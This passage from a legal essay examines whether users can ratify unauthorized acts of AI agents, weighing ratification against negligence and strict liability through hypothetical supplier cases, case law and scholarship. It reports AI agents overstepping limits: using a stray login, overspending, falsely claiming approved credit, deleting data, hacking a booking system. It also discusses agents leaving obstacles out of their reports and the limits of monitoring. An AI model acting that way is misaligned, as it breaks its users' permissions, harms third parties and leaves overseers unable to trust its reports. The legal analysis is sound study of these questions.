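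The English rule has one useful effect, which is to give users a reason to make their software identify itself. A user who could not ratify a purchase by a disguised AI agent might be unable to enforce a good bargain. But the same user could also escape a bad one, so someone who expects trouble might well prefer the disguise.

### "An act done by another"

A court that strictly followed the Restatement might never reach these distinctions, because under the official commentary, computer programs cannot be legal agents. *Kristensen* would also help a defendant, since the court refused to apply ratification where the actor was not an agent and did not claim to be one.

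Supporters can reply that ratification does not require an existing agency relationship. A principal can ratify the act of a stranger who falsely claimed to represent them, even though the stranger had never agreed to act for the principal and owed them no loyalty at the time. DeMott's point that software cannot consent to be an agent is therefore a weaker objection to ratification than to actual authority. An AI agent that tells S it is ordering for the firm has purported to act for the firm in any ordinary sense of the word.

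This reply only partly supports the view. Ratification gives an act the effect it would have had if an agent with actual authority had done it. A human stranger could have been that agent if the principal had asked, but software could not, at least under the Restatement's definition. Supporters would need a court to accept something like Gervais and Nay's position that an AI system's conduct can have legal consequences for its user even if the system has no legal status.

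A plaintiff might instead argue that the company running the software was the user's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, as Frankfurt Kurnit describes it, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells AI screening tools, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used them. Workday is a company, so it can be a legal agent. If the company that runs an AI agent likewise acted for the user, the user could ratify what the company did.

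The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* weighs against this view. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called Perplexity's software "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. If courts applied that reasoning more widely, they would treat the agent's actions as the user's own, and there would be no one else's act for the user to ratify.

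However, the court limited its decision. It was interpreting the word "access" in a computer-crime statute, and it was worried about exposing ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability. It said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the opinion as an invitation for courts to examine exactly what a provider does for its users. A provider that does enough might become the legally relevant actor, although nobody knows how much that is. Even the ruling on access may not be final, since FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case.

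Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* considers a more elaborate solution, in which the AI system operates through an "algorithmic entity" such as a company. The company would be a legal person, so a user could appoint it as an agent and ratify its acts. This might suit an investment fund, but it would not help S or R, because few people set up a company for an AI agent before asking it to compare parts suppliers.

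### Borrowing ratification without the rest of agency law

A court could also accept that software is not a legal agent and still apply ratification by analogy, reasoning that the firm made the same choice as a principal who keeps what an unauthorized human agent bought. But agency rules depend on one another, so the court would have to decide which other rules to apply as well.

Fiduciary duties are probably the easiest to set aside. They govern how a legal agent must treat the principal, while S and R concern only whether the act binds the firm. The law already separates these questions when the agent is a child. Chopra and White point out that a child who cannot make a contract for herself can make one for an adult. Section 184 of the Indian Contract Act lets any person act as an agent toward outsiders but makes only adults of sound mind responsible to the principal. But a child, unlike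 software, is a person. Chopra and White also concede that an agent must ordinarily understand the nature of the act, a requirement that courts would have to adapt for software.

Ratification also normally entitles the agent to any commission due and ends the principal's claims against the agent for exceeding permission. A court should be wary of a developer who might argue by analogy that a firm that keeps the parts has given up any claim that the software was defective, because the firm may keep them only to limit its losses. DeMott notes that in the United States even a human agent is not released when the principal ratified to avoid a loss. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving claims against the agent.

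S would have a claim against a human buyer who exceeded her permission, and losing that claim is harder to accept. Chopra and White do not consider the loss significant, because outsiders seldom rely on such claims, and they suggest that S might have a product liability claim against the software's designer. Such claims against buyers may be rare, but S would need one in exactly the cases where the firm refuses to pay. A product liability claim would be a poor substitute, since S would have to prove that the software was defective and then persuade a court to compensate a purely financial loss.

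A court could avoid much of this problem by keeping the tool rule for contracts and using ratification only for wrongs. The firm could not refuse S's order merely because its software had exceeded a limit, so S would not need to sue anyone else. R would gain a claim that it lacks under the tool view, and the firm would not gain a free option, because there is no bargain with R to accept or reject. This approach would be somewhat inconsistent, because the court would treat the same software as the firm's instrument when it ordered parts and as something closer to an agent when it logged in to R's site.

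Whether courts would accept that may depend on why they think ratification binds anyone. In DeMott's account, the principal's informed consent to a specific act is central. That makes the analogy fairly easy, because the user is the one who consents, whatever kind of thing acted. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, studies how a principal's silence can create a contract, with an emphasis on fifteen Supreme Court cases. He concludes instead that ratification belongs to the law that holds principals responsible for what they do through others, and does not rest on the principal's personal assent. On that account, proving that the firm knew about the login and approved would not be enough for R, which would first have to persuade the court that the firm had acted through someone else.

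## The view that liability should follow care and control, whatever the user later accepts

By the time the firm decides whether to keep R's prices, the AI agent has already used the login. Many lawyers who write about AI agents would judge the firm, or the developer, on earlier decisions: which accounts the agent could reach, how thoroughly it was tested, whether it had to ask before spending money, and what records it kept. Keeping or deleting the price comparison doesn't change those decisions, so on this view it should not settle whether anyone owes R compensation.

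Supporters disagree about whether companies should pay only when they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence) or even when they took them all (strict liability). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this a core dispute. It matters in practice in the United States because, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents.

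### Reasonable care

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a foreseeable harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, identify two forms of negligence by people who delegate work. Negligent selection is choosing an agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision is failing to train, monitor or control it reasonably. The paper applies both to AI agents.

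R could ask why the firm had left the login where its AI agent could find it, and whether anyone had told the agent which accounts were off limits. R could also ask how the firm enforced the $5,000 spending limit. If the limit was only written in the instructions, it depended on the agent following them, whereas a payment card with a $5,000 ceiling would have capped spending even if the agent ignored them.

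Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while norms about reasonable AI safety are still emerging. But he expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

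Foreseeability could cause more trouble. The think tank interface points to harms that neither the developer nor the user intended or reasonably foresaw. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injury, Abungu (2026) expects defendants to argue that they took care and could not have imagined what happened. The article rejects the argument that a developer should escape liability because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. The same reasoning would help R, because after the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, a firm could hardly call it unimaginable that an AI agent would find and use a stray credential.

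Hawthorne, however, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Making victims bear the loss from blameless accidents may be tolerable when such accidents are rare. It would be harder to defend if careful firms' AI agents regularly broke into other people's systems, because the firms would keep the savings from automation while outsiders such as R bore the losses.

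R's loss is still an obstacle because it is purely financial. Lawfare describes a general duty to avoid harming people and property, with more limited duties for other injuries. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts extend the duty to economic and emotional injuries when a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that other products run on) behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Using someone else's login might qualify. Ramakrishnan would also borrow product liability's "malfunction doctrine," under which a plaintiff can use the failure itself as evidence of a defect without identifying what went wrong inside the product. These reforms concern foundation models, so they would probably help R more against the developer than against the firm.

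### Liability without fault

People who blast with dynamite must generally pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were, because debris can still land in the wrong place. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI also poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He would apply the same rule to AI, which might make the user and the company hosting the model jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Judges and juries would not have to work out what careful AI development looks like.

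Porcaro's main example is the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that its models were responsible, so it could not have ratified the breach during that time. Under strict liability, its ignorance would not have affected whether it was liable.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for risks of physical harm, not financial loss or data theft. A court might also accept the comparison with dynamite for a model whose hacking ability is being tested with few safeguards, but not for software that compares the prices of machine parts, even though either could lead to an intrusion.

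People also disagree about who should pay. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the breach, would place civil and even criminal responsibility on whoever runs the model, including a company running a model someone else developed. Gabison and Xian describe an economic argument that providers should pay, because the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and users often cannot detect a defect in an AI agent or change how it works. The argument is weaker for R's login, because the firm could have removed the password more easily than the provider could have anticipated it.

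Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want courts to judge AI by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone had in mind. The standard might be reasonable care for some activities, strict liability for others, and the highest level of care where an AI program does the work of a fiduciary. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. For contracts, this leads to much the same result as UETA, because the principal cannot object that it did not know what the AI agent was doing.

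Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law can drop its usual intent requirements for AI programs. The best justification for requiring proof of a guilty mind is usually that a looser rule would frighten people out of lawful speech or other valuable conduct. Software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened, so they would have the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human would be liable only for a knowing or reckless act, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the software to take reasonable care.

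That last rule would let R sue without proving that anyone meant to enter its site, but only if the firm had been careless. The principle about replacing human agents suggests a broader claim, like the vicarious liability claim R would probably have had if a human buyer had used the login. Ayres and Balkin use vicarious liability as a model for AI, so they might well accept the broader claim. If so, R would have little need to rely on ratification.

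### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would apply different rules depending on how the harmful step related to the user's plan.

- **Pure tool use.** The user controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective or lacks proper warnings.
- **Collaboration.** The user and the AI system divide the planning. If the user sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Liability should then fall on the developer or on the company that deployed the agent, unless the user "controlled or knowingly approved the means". If a person instead acts on the AI system's advice, as when a lawyer files a brief citing invented cases, the rules on malpractice and negligent misrepresentation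 divide the blame. Much depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear.
- **Autonomous drift.** The AI agent pursues an aim the user never gave it. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from work so complete that the employer stops being liable. The developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would classify each harmful step from the log of instructions, actions and approvals. It would check whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals linked that goal to the step, and whether the step fell within the AI agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary, such as making a legally binding commitment, without asking for confirmation.

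Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or at least some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's analysis, the sponsorship was an unauthorized means to an authorized end, so the developer or deployer may be liable if the product allowed such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A court considering ratification would look instead at what Heyneman did after he woke up. He refused the sponsorship, and his later payment looks more like a new bargain than acceptance of the sponsorship deal.

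In the parts example, the $8,000 order and the use of R's login are both wrongs that would probably count as collaboration, because each served the goal the firm had set but exceeded the AI agent's permission. R would therefore have to pursue mainly the developer, whether or not the firm kept the prices.

The comparison with contractors is open to doubt, because a firm can rewrite its AI agent's instructions, take away its tools and stop it halfway through a task, which is more control than most clients have over a contractor. Unlike Yao, Gabison and Xian assume that the principal exercises enough control to be vicariously liable. R also cannot sue the AI agent as it could a human contractor, so excusing the firm leaves R without compensation unless a court makes the developer pay.

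### Supervising software that works faster than people

A negligence rule assumes that people can supervise AI agents to some useful degree. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents will transfer. A commission motivates a human buyer who wants money, but it may not motivate an AI agent. Programming the agent to seek money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often cause harm because they cannot do an unfamiliar task well, which better incentives would not fix.

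AI agents are difficult for people to monitor because they may act too quickly, on too large a scale and in ways that are too hard to interpret. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but Kolt warns that they are prone to the same failures. Monitoring also only identifies problems, and enforcement is limited too. A business that depends on an AI agent may find it costly to shut the agent down, and fines or disgrace do not deter software.

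Kolt's doubts about monitoring are a problem for ratification, which requires the user to have learned what the AI agent did, and also for negligence. If reasonable checking would not have caught the use of R's login in time, the firm was not careless to miss it. This is a reason either to adopt strict liability or to restrict AI agents before they start work.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, favor restrictions on what AI agents can do. They use agency law to identify harms and software engineering to find ways to avoid them. One way is to use an application programming interface (API), through which one program can request certain actions from another. An ordering API could reject any order above $5,000, however the AI agent had interpreted its instructions. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents.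 They would also train AI agents to respect duties of loyalty and have them explain themselves in ways that help users correct or prevent actions. If the firm had seen such an explanation before checkout, it could have stopped the order, and there would have been nothing to ratify.

APIs enforce only the permissions that someone has set. PocketOS's token could do more than the company realized, and R's site would presumably have accepted the login from anyone who had it. Still, a court can examine how a firm set its permissions without understanding the model's internal workings.

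It can do so only if somebody kept records. Srinivasan (2026) urges policymakers to act before harms force courts to improvise, by requiring systems that trace what AI agents did. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if logs are missing or incomplete. That would matter to R, which has no access to the firm's records or the developer's.

Developers make many of the earliest decisions about access and testing, yet Rossini finds the most serious gaps in liability among them. Europe also has a liability gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation after the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. Axios reports that a separate directive on defective products, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from commercial AI software. But that directive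 compensates only individuals, so it would not help a business such as R.

### The parts order under each rule

The table compares R's claims against the firm. It relies on three uncertain assumptions: that R can recover for a financial loss, that strict liability applies to users of AI agents, and that a court would extend ratification to software.

| What the firm did | Negligence | Strict liability | Ratification |
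|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly left the login within reach and never learned of its use | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Carelessly left the login within reach, then found out and deleted the prices | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Took reasonable care and never learned of the login's use | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Took reasonable care, then found out and kept using the prices | Not liable | Liable | Liable |

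The first row is the best argument against relying on ratification alone. A firm that leaves passwords unsecured and never reads its AI agent's reports would usually escape liability under ratification, because it does not know the material facts. R's loss is the same whether or not the firm reads the reports. In the second row, the firm responds well by deleting the prices once it finds out, but this does not undo the intrusion or make up for its earlier carelessness.

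Negligence matters less to S, whose claim for the price does not depend on fault. But if a court decided that the order did not bind the firm, and the firm promptly returned the parts, ratification would give S nothing. S might still claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, if the firm had carelessly allowed its software to tell sellers that the firm's credit was approved. S would then recover losses such as shipping costs, but not the $8,000.

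### What a careful user does next

Defenders of ratification can accept all of this. Courts already apply several rules side by side to human agents. An employer can be liable for careless hiring or supervision, for a wrong an employee committed on the job, and for ratifying a wrong committed outside the job. R could likewise sue a careless firm for negligence and use ratification against a careful firm that knowingly kept the prices.

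An incident in Australia illustrates why the user's later choice might deserve separate treatment. Axios reports that a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If he knew this and went anyway, he chose to take another person's place, whereas if he didn't know, he merely benefited from that person's bad luck. Ratification distinguishes between these cases, but negligence and strict liability do not, because they depend on the hacking and what came before it.

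Yao's exception for users who "knowingly approved the means" could even cover ratification if it included approval given after the act. Yao probably has prior approval in mind, since the proposed safeguard is to make the AI agent ask before it acts.

Supporters of the care-and-control view can answer that knowingly keeping a benefit justifies only making the user give up that benefit. Suppose the careful firm saved $500 by using R's prices, while R spent $20,000 investigating the intrusion. The firm's decision to keep the prices did not cause R's expense, yet ratification could make the firm liable for it by treating the intrusion as authorized from the start. This is a serious objection to applying ratification to wrongs, though it is weaker if the firm knew about R's costs when it decided to keep the prices.

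## What the user must know

To hold the firm liable because it kept the prices, R has to show what the firm knew when it kept them. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of the material facts and did not realize it. But a principal who accepts an act while aware of not knowing the material facts has chosen to take a risk and is bound. Lawyers call this willful ignorance. Venable's article for companies that use AI agents defines ratification only for a principal who knows the material facts, so a reader could miss that ignorance is not always a defense.

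People rarely record a decision not to find something out, so the Restatement's comments let a judge or jury infer actual knowledge from the circumstances. A jury may also infer that a principal chose to remain ignorant if the principal knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and accepted the act anyway. The jury does not have to draw that inference, and a firm could answer that it noticed something odd but honestly believed an innocent explanation.

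For supplier S, the material facts include the price of the order and probably the false claim about approved credit. For supplier R, the main material fact is that the AI agent used a login without permission. The firm probably would not need to know that this was illegal, since the test concerns facts, not law.

### Failing to ask and failing to look

Willful ignorance differs from negligence, though its test also refers to a reasonable person, because it depends on what the principal had already noticed. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an agent selling a property who sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundation. She knows that they suggest termites but doesn't check because she doesn't want to delay the sale, so she has reason to know about the termites. If she had never inspected the property, she might have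 broken a duty to inspect, and in that sense should have known about the termites, but she would have seen nothing that pointed to them.

A firm that never looks at its AI agent's work is like the agent who skipped the inspection. R may be able to sue the firm for negligence, but carelessness does not show that the firm chose anything about the login. A firm that sees a sign of trouble and decides not to follow it up is in a weaker position. English judges call this "blind-eye knowledge" in marine insurance cases, where a shipowner suspects that a ship is unseaworthy and deliberately avoids finding out.

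### The student loan calls

The Ninth Circuit's *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019) shows how far judges can disagree about where that line falls. Henderson stopped repaying her student loans after some financial difficulty, and five debt collectors began calling her. She said that from 2009 they called every 30 to 40 minutes, on a number she had not provided in connection with the loans. Federal law lets collectors search for a debtor's other phone numbers, which is called skip tracing, and use automatic dialers. But it generally forbids them to autodial a cell phone number they found by skip tracing, because the debtor has not consented to those calls.

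USA Funds owned the loans and had hired Navient to service them. Navient had hired the collectors, so USA Funds had no contract with the companies making the calls. It had access to Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors' performance, and it reviewed their calling notes when it had a problem with their practices. It could not fire a collector, but it could ask Navient to replace one and could fire Navient if Navient refused.

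USA Funds also audited the collectors every year. According to the majority, its audits from 2000, 2009 and 2010 found calls to numbers that borrowers had not agreed to. USA Funds noted "improper collection practices" and recommended corrective action. Navient kept using the same collectors, USA Funds did not object, and the borrowers' payments continued to come in. USA Funds also knew that some of its collectors had been sued over their calls.

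Henderson sued USA Funds, Navient and several collectors, but the trial court had jurisdiction only over USA Funds. It then ruled for USA Funds without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one.

Judge Dorothy Nelson, writing for the majority, held that a jury could find ratification in two ways. It could infer actual knowledge from the audits and from USA Funds' awareness that skip tracing and autodialing were ubiquitous in the industry. It could also find willful ignorance, because the same facts should have prompted USA Funds to investigate further. USA Funds had given vague instructions, set no standards for the calls, did not monitor skip tracing and passed complaints on to Navient. The majority thought the evidence suggested that it had set things up this way to avoid knowing. The court left it to a jury to decide whether USA Funds had ratified the calls.

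Judge Jay Bybee accepted the same two routes but thought the evidence supported neither. Henderson's lawyers had asked about audits from 2000 and 2010 that found calls to incorrect numbers. But nobody had asked USA Funds' witness whether the collectors had found those numbers by skip tracing, and nothing showed that they had autodialed them. Bybee also objected that USA Funds had not ignored the problems it learned of. It had told Navient and asked for corrections, and Navient had sometimes withheld payment from collectors, suspended them or given them less work. He wrote that holding USA Funds responsible because it knew what was common in its industry was "not a theory of ratification—it is strict liability". He suspected that USA Funds might be shielding itself from the worst of the debt-collection business, but he thought Congress or the regulators should deal with that.

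Bybee seems right that the evidence of actual knowledge was weak. An audit that finds a wrong number does not show how the collector got it or dialed it. The majority has a better case on willful ignorance, because USA Funds had found problems with collectors' calls more than once and could easily have asked how they were choosing the numbers. It is harder to say whether recommending a correction was enough. Bybee voted to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit denied the request in May 2019, and no judge asked for a vote on rehearing by the full court.

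The majority contrasted USA Funds with the defendants in *Hodgin v. UTC* (4th Cir. 2018), manufacturers that sold home security systems to retailers through distributors. After consumers complained about the retailers' telemarketing calls, the manufacturers investigated and ended their agreements with the offenders. A firm that finds a strange entry in its AI agent's report can protect itself similarly by finding out what happened and stopping the agent from doing it again. At least under the majority's approach, the firm would be at greater risk if it complained to the developer every month but kept using the results.

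### "Full and complete knowledge"

*Henderson* is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction. The instruction requires a conscious decision to approve and a principal "in possession of full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Willful ignorance is by definition less than full knowledge. The comment on the instruction cites decisions from 1963 and 1974 but not *Henderson*, although the latest revision came in March 2025, six years after that case.

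One could try to reconcile the two by treating willful ignorance as knowledge, as courts do in some other areas of law, but jurors would be unlikely to work that out. A plaintiff like R might therefore get past summary judgment by relying on *Henderson* and then lose at trial because the judge read the model instruction to the jury unchanged. R's lawyers would need to ask for a version that explains willful ignorance.

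R would also probably be suing under state law, but *Henderson* applied federal common law. When the majority amended its opinion in May 2019, it distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Batzel v. Smith*, on the ground that *Batzel* concerned California's agency principles, which are distinct from the Restatement's.

California law has a similar tension. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's instruction quote *Bate v. Marsteller* (1959), which requires a principal to know all the material facts even when the ratification is only implied. But in *Volandri v. Hlobil*, a California court wrote that a principal may be bound without full knowledge if the ignorance comes from failing to investigate circumstances that would have led a reasonable person to inquire. The state's Civil Code goes further for people who accept the benefits of a transaction, giving them its obligations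 "so far as the facts are known or ought to be known" to them. S could use that wording against a firm that merely ought to have checked the price.

California also lets a principal rescind a ratification made with "imperfect knowledge of the material facts" (*Ca. Civ. Code § 2314*). A user who approved an order because of a misleading summary could rescind the approval after learning the truth. It is less clear that a user who had ignored a warning could do so, since that would undo much of the rule in *Volandri*.

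### From the output to the log

Suppose the AI agent gives the firm's purchasing manager only a table of prices. R then has almost no case for ratification. Casebriefs' *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* summarizes a dispute over a farm that a husband and wife owned in equal shares. The husband leased it with an option to buy, on terms his wife had not accepted. A principal who receives the proceeds of such a deal does not ratify it without full knowledge of the material circumstances. The purchasing manager likewise benefits from the login without knowing about it.

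When the user finds out also matters. In *Martin v. Hickman* (Arkansas, 1897), an agent exceeded his authority in buying some property, and the principal found out only after he had resold it and could no longer put things back as they were. His acceptance of the property therefore did not ratify the purchase. The same reasoning could protect a firm that fitted S's parts into its machines before it saw an invoice and realized that the order came to $8,000.

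The output itself can give the manager reason to ask how the AI agent got R's figures, for example if the table labels them "member price" and she knows that the firm has never been a member. She can't tell from the label alone that the agent used a stolen or borrowed login, because R might have published its member prices or sent them as a promotion. But if she notices the label, understands it and decides not to ask, R has some basis for arguing that she was willfully ignorant.

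A summary gives the user more information but can also mislead. The AI agent might report that it has ordered parts from S but leave out the price. In a 1914 Arkansas case, a business knew that someone had made an unauthorized contract in its name but did not know all the terms. By taking the benefits anyway, it ratified the whole contract. A manager who accepts the parts without asking what they cost would be in a similar position, because she knows she doesn't know the price.

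Now suppose the summary gives the price as $4,800. The manager still doesn't know the true price, but she thinks she does, so section 4.06 protects her. Operator made this kind of error when it understated the cost of Fowler's eggs. Oddly, a false figure can leave a user better protected than a blank. This makes sense if ratification depends on consent, because only the user who saw the blank could have decided to accept the order at any price. The manager is protected only until the invoice arrives, after which she has to decide knowing the true price.

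A specific warning makes it much harder to plead ignorance. In *Perkins v. Rich*, Rich, who was in effect a church's president and treasurer, had mortgaged church property without authority. A master, appointed by the court to hear the evidence, found that the church had ratified his actions by failing to assert its rights after it was on notice of unusually large spending, and that a reasonable inquiry would have uncovered the mortgages. If the firm's bank alerted it to an $8,000 payment to a supplier that nobody recognized, S could make the same argument.

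General warnings should count for much less. Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes, and incidents such as the PocketOS deletion have made the news. If that were enough, every user would be on inquiry about every task, and Bybee's complaint about strict liability would be fair. Even the *Henderson* majority combined USA Funds' general knowledge of industry practice with audit findings about its own collectors.

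In the hardest case, which is likely to be common, the AI agent's provider keeps a complete log of every page the agent visited and every login it used, and the firm can open the log at any time but nobody does. The log does not give the firm actual knowledge, because no person there has learned anything from it. It is also not what agency law calls a notification, because it is an automatic record that nobody addressed to the firm in order to affect legal rights. A letter from R to the firm's legal department complaining about the login would be a notification, and it could take effect even if the department never passed it on.

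The existence of the log alone also does not give the firm a reason to investigate, since most of what it contains will be routine. A firm that ignores the log may be careless, but it has not noticed any particular fact that calls for an explanation. *Henderson* is consistent with this. USA Funds had access to many reports, but the majority based its conclusion mainly on what USA Funds had found in its audits.

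An unread log does not by itself give a user knowledge or a reason to inquire, but it can make ignoring a separate warning much harder to excuse. If the manager sees the "member price" label and could find an explanation in the log within a minute, her failure to look seems more like a decision. It seems less like one if the explanation is buried in 40,000 lines of technical entries that she could not interpret.

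Reading the log is usually enough to establish knowledge, but not always. An entry might record only that the AI agent "authenticated with stored credentials", which would mean little to someone who assumed the credentials belonged to the firm. The reader's job may also matter. Courts can treat what one part of a company knows as known to the rest, as *Bockhorst* showed with State Farm's employees. An engineer who reads the log while investigating suspicious logins probably gives the firm knowledge of R's login. The case is weaker if a trainee scrolls past the entry while looking for something else.

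### Whether the AI agent's own information counts

R might try to avoid these problems by arguing that the firm knew about the login because the AI agent did. The law often reasons this way about human agents. DeMott gives the example of an art collector who hires a man to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, he discovers that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land, but he doesn't tell the collector. The law treats her as if she had known, even though the agent broke his duty to tell her, so she takes the land subject to the claim. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge.

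DeMott prefers to justify imputation by the principal's control over the agent. The collector chose the agent, gave him instructions and decided how to pay him. If his commission depends on completing the purchase, she has given him a reason to keep bad news to himself. Without imputation, principals could profit from an agent's silence when a deal went well and plead ignorance when it went badly.

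Some of this carries over to AI agents, since a user can tell an agent to report only the final result and the developer can design it to keep its reports short. Mik reports that DeMott's 2026 article accepts that imputation could "simplify litigation" over AI agents by reducing the legal effect of their opacity. But DeMott presents this as one consequence of treating software as a legal agent, which she opposes. If software cannot be a legal agent, as Kleinberger's agency textbook (2011) also holds, there is nobody whose knowledge the law could impute.

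Mik is more worried that users might be charged with knowing every material fact that the AI agent could access, had processed or could reasonably have inferred. She also points out that lawyers developed the doctrine for knowledge in human brains, and that an AI model's "knowledge" is difficult to extract from the neural network weights that store it.

Imputing an AI agent's knowledge to its user could go too far if courts follow the American rule rather than the English one. In an English case from 1884, a company's secretary learned at a relative's funeral that someone had a claim over shares in the company. The court did not impute this knowledge to the company because he had not been there on company business. Most American courts, DeMott explains, would ask only whether the fact was material to his duties, however he had learned it. A language model learns a great deal from its training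 data before any user gives it a task. Under the American rule, R could argue that the firm knew anything in that data that was relevant to buying parts. If courts do impute AI agents' knowledge, the English rule would work better because it would count only what the agent encountered while working for the firm.

Even then, imputation would have a limited purpose, because it governs the principal's relations with third parties, not with the agent (DeMott and Tan 2025). If a court imputed the AI agent's information to the firm for R's benefit, the developer should not be able to use the same fiction against the firm in a dispute over whether the developer's product was defective.

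An agent who takes an unauthorized step normally knows about it. If that knowledge automatically passed to the principal, the requirement that the principal know the material facts before ratifying would exclude almost nothing. The firm would ratify the use of R's login by keeping the price table, even if no human knew that the AI agent had logged in. Ratification is supposed to depend on the principal's choice, and the firm would be bound without having had a choice.

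In *Bourne v. Root* (1932), the California Court of Appeal rejected this kind of reasoning. Root claimed that Bourne, a director and the treasurer of a cement company, had promised him a commission of ten cents on every sack he sold to a paving firm. Bourne had no authority to make that promise, but Root argued that the company had ratified it by accepting the sales. No one else at the company was shown to have known about the promise, and the court refused to attribute to the company what Bourne knew about a matter outside his authority. Root lost against the company, although the court revived his claim against Bourne personally.

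The Restatement is not fully explicit on this point. Its general rule on imputation, section 5.03, covers facts that are material to the agent's duties. An agent who exceeds her permission usually has a duty to tell the principal, so R could argue that the rule covers her knowledge of the excess. Courts sometimes describe the rule more narrowly. The American Law Institute (2018) notes an Eleventh Circuit decision about homeowners whose roofers had opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on them. The court referred to knowledge that an agent acquires while acting within the scope of authority. That wording would cover what a roofer learns by opening a package he is supposed to open, but not what an AI agent learns by using a login it has no permission to use.

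Section 4.06 also counts against the circular argument, because its comments describe actual knowledge or a choice to proceed without it, and imputed knowledge is neither. DeMott's essay on ratification adds that a principal's consent has to be specific and informed, which a legal fiction like imputed knowledge cannot make it. Her work on imputation discusses a related rule for agents who act against the principal's interests. American courts charge the principal with such an agent's knowledge if the principal keeps the benefit "knowing the circumstances of the agent's conduct", so the principal must first learn those circumstances other than by imputation.

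R can still rely on what another person at the firm knew. If an employee responsible for the firm's accounts learns about the login, imputing that knowledge to the firm is not circular, because the employee did not take the unauthorized step. A separate program that monitors the AI agent is a harder case. It did not use the login either, but a court that refuses to impute one program's information to the firm has little reason to impute another's. If the monitoring program sends an alert to an employee who reads it, R can rely on the employee's knowledge instead.

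### What AI agents leave out

Users therefore depend heavily on what AI agents report. An obstacle that the agent leaves out of its report is often the fact that would have made the user ask questions. If the agent had told the firm that R's prices were behind a login page, the manager would have wondered how they ended up in the table. Without that information she has nothing to follow up, so her ignorance is likely to be honest and R's claim of ratification would fail.

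A firm that reads the log may still learn little if the log is mainly the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If that text never mentioned the login, the firm could read every line and still not know about it. A record made by other software, such as a list of the websites and logins the AI agent used, would be better evidence of what happened and of what a reader could have known.

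Users may be able to get fuller reports by asking for them. A firm that never thought to ask is at worst careless. But if the firm had been receiving reports of obstacles and told its AI agent to stop including them, R could argue that the firm had arranged not to know, much as the *Henderson* majority suspected USA Funds had done.

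## When keeping the benefit, or staying silent, counts as consent

Suppose the firm's purchasing manager now knows everything that matters about S's order and R's login. She can know this without having consented to either. If she writes to S that the firm will pay, she expressly ratifies the order. More often, people in her position carry on with their work, and a court has to decide whether what they did or failed to do amounted to consent.

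### Conduct, silence and benefits

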